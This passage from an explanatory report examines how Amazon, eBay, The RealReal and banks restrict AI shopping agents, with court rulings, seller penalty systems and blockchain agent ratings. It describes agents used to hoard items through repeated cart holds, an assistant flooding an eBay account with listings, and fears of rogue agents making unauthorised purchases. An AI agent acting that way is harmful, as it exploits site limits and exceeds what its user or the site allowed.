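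Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*. This could equally reflect a general worry about outside software or a wish to keep customers using Amazon's own assistant. The security explanation would be more convincing if Amazon published a standard and admitted any agent that met it.

### Amazon against Perplexity

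Around late 2024, Amazon reportedly asked the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, to stop using agents in Amazon's store. Perplexity agreed but later started again, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). In November 2025, Amazon sent a formal demand to stop, arguing that agents made shopping worse for customers. It also sued for unauthorised access and computer fraud.

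Perplexity called this "bullying". In a statement that Futurism quotes, it accused Amazon of wanting to eliminate users' rights "so that it can sell more ads right now".

A federal court temporarily barred the agent from buying on Amazon in March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court reasoned that a customer's permission was not enough once the website's operator had expressly withdrawn its own. Cooley noted a serious counterargument, that a site's terms perhaps should not override a customer's decision to let an agent use their own account.

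The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August. It considered Amazon unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

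Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The August ruling decided only whether a temporary order should stand, and the lawsuit was still going on when Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) covered it. Rijo therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. The ruling also did not stop Amazon from using its own software against agents, as it did with Muse that September.

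The court's reasoning could still affect whom a marketplace penalises. With a consumer agent, the company that supplies and runs the software shares the operator's role with the customer who tells it what to do. If the customer is the one using the site, the customer's account is a sensible place to record an offence, which would suit misconduct that the customer ordered. But a fault that appears across thousands of customers' agents is better evidence against the company.

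### eBay's rule on human review

eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" that place orders without human review. This works like a role ban imposed in advance on every such agent. An agent may help a customer find a watch, but a person has to approve the purchase.

In November, eBay also began restricting browsing by some agents. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a customer whose Muse agent sent a daily list of watches on eBay for some weeks, then reported that the site had blocked it. When reporters from The Verge tried other searches, Muse sometimes sent them to outside websites that copied eBay's listings. Access was still inconsistent on 12 November.

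eBay told The Verge that it had no blanket ban. It allows AI search and some navigation with an agent's help, but blocks unauthorised scraping, meaning automated copying of its pages, including to train AI models. It did not explain why Muse had lost access, and Meta declined to comment. Without a stated offence, Meta cannot know what to repair, and outsiders cannot tell whether Muse broke a rule.

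A spokesperson also said that eBay was in talks with potential partners about letting outside agents bring in new customers, so some agents may gain access through a business deal. The review site Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence, according to Neely. Shopify, by contrast, has opened a catalogue of 1 billion listings to shoppers' agents.

### A loophole at The RealReal

The clearest misuse came from a test by reporters from The Verge. The RealReal, which sells second-hand luxury goods, reserves an item for 20 minutes when a shopper puts it in a cart. The reporters used Muse to keep items on hold for hours, so that nobody else could buy them. According to Yildirim, The RealReal responded by making it harder for shopping agents to log in, fill a cart or check out.

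That response also affects agents that have never hoarded anything. A limit on holds would be more precise. Keeping one item for ten hours takes 30 consecutive holds, so if each account could hold the same item only twice a day, a hoarder would need 15 accounts. Honest customers could still shop through agents, and the rule would also apply to people who hoard by hand. The limit would work only if The RealReal could stop one person from opening 15 accounts.

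### Blocks by mistake

eBay did once act against an individual account, but it mistook the customer's agent for a thief. In October, Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct when more than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay profile in quick succession. eBay removed them, reset his password and locked the account. Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like 'complete anarchy'* (2026) quotes its email, which warned that someone "may have accessed it without your permission".

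If a thief had taken over the account, a fast lock would have been the right response. The lock resembles quarantine because eBay acted on a suspicion and told the account's owner what it suspected. But the advice to run antivirus software didn't help someone whose own assistant was the cause. It would have been better for eBay to ask in the notice whether he had authorised an agent, and to let him restore the listings if he had.

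Other agents run into defences against scrapers and fraud, even at shops that want their business. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, gives the example of Walmart, a partner of the agents' makers. Anti-bot software cannot reliably distinguish an agent acting for a customer from a malicious program. Meta, Walmart, the payment company Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses. If a marketplace could see which customer an agent was serving, it could warn or restrict only that customer.

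The table compares the five cases.

| Case | What was restricted | Warning | Way back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Amazon | One company's shopping agent | A request, then a formal demand | Successful appeal in court | Unauthorised access and a worse experience for customers |
| Muse on Amazon | A whole product | A request to Meta | Amazon's permission | Security, privacy and transparency |
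| Muse on eBay | A whole product, inconsistently | Not stated | Not stated | None given for Muse |
| Agents on The RealReal | Shopping agents in general | Not stated | Not stated | Agents could hold items for hours |
| Wennerberg on eBay | One customer's account | None before the lock | Password reset | Suspected hacking |

Only Perplexity faced anything like escalation, from a request to a formal demand and then a lawsuit. It had agreed to stop but then resumed, which is a good reason for a stronger response.

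### A comparison with banks

Some US financial companies also began blocking agents from customers' accounts in the autumn. Neely names JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab, which cited security. Yildirim reports that banks feared unauthorised purchases by rogue agents. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) reports that American Express warned customers in late November that agents signing in with their credentials might no longer be able to connect. A light first penalty makes little sense for a bank, since an agent's first offence could empty an account.

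### How the same companies treat human sellers

Amazon's system for human sellers is much closer to a full ladder of sanctions. Under rules it had published by 2024, each seller has an Account Health Rating between 0 and 1,000. A new seller starts at 200, the lowest score that Amazon counts as healthy. Fulfilled orders add points, and violations deduct them according to their seriousness. A seller with between 100 and 199 points is "at risk", and Amazon may deactivate an account that falls below 100. It can also deactivate an account immediately for the most serious violations. Sellers can dispute a violation, or appeal a deactivation by explaining what went wrong and what they have changed.

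A single violation can therefore put a newcomer at risk, while a seller with 600 points has plenty of room for mistakes. This is close to Polinsky and Shavell's idea of reserving leniency for those with a clean record. It also gives sellers a reason to keep an old account, since a new one starts at 200.

eBay uses a similar range of penalties. It can remove a listing, show a seller's goods lower in search results, restrict buying or selling, or suspend the account. Both companies also act against linked accounts. Amazon may deactivate all of a seller's accounts if one is not in good standing, and eBay does not allow suspended users to trade through another account.

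These rules depend on knowing who the sellers are. Since 2023, US law has required online marketplaces to verify the bank, tax and contact details of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue from new goods within a year. A seller can still use a relative's name or set up another company, but that takes more effort than registering a wallet.

If the translation company sold through such a marketplace, its agents could trade under the company's seller account, and the existing ladder of sanctions would cover them. The ladder is harder to apply to shopping agents because it is for sellers, and a customer who lets Muse browse for watches has no seller rating to lose. Meta could hardly evade a block by renaming a product with millions of users, but an unknown operator could rename its agent in an afternoon.

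### After a bad rating on a blockchain

In permissionless markets, by contrast, anyone can enter and nobody has the general power to remove a seller. ERC-8004 records feedback but attaches no penalty to it. After a bad score, the translation agent keeps its number, wallet and web address, and can still receive x402 payments. A website that lists agents may hide it, and a careful buyer's software may avoid it. A facilitator could refuse to settle its payments, but the agent could switch to another.

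The counts described earlier show that most identities have no working service behind them, but they don't explain why. These identities could include names that operators abandoned, agents still in preparation, and names registered in bulk and never used.

The counts also don't show how many sellers changed names to escape bad ratings. To estimate that, a researcher would have to identify badly rated sellers and check whether the same wallet, or one funded from the same source, registered a new identity soon afterwards. This would still miss operators who funded a new wallet from a different source.

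Many sellers may not need a new name. A seller with only a few ratings can post praise from a second wallet for a few cents, which may be easier than starting again.
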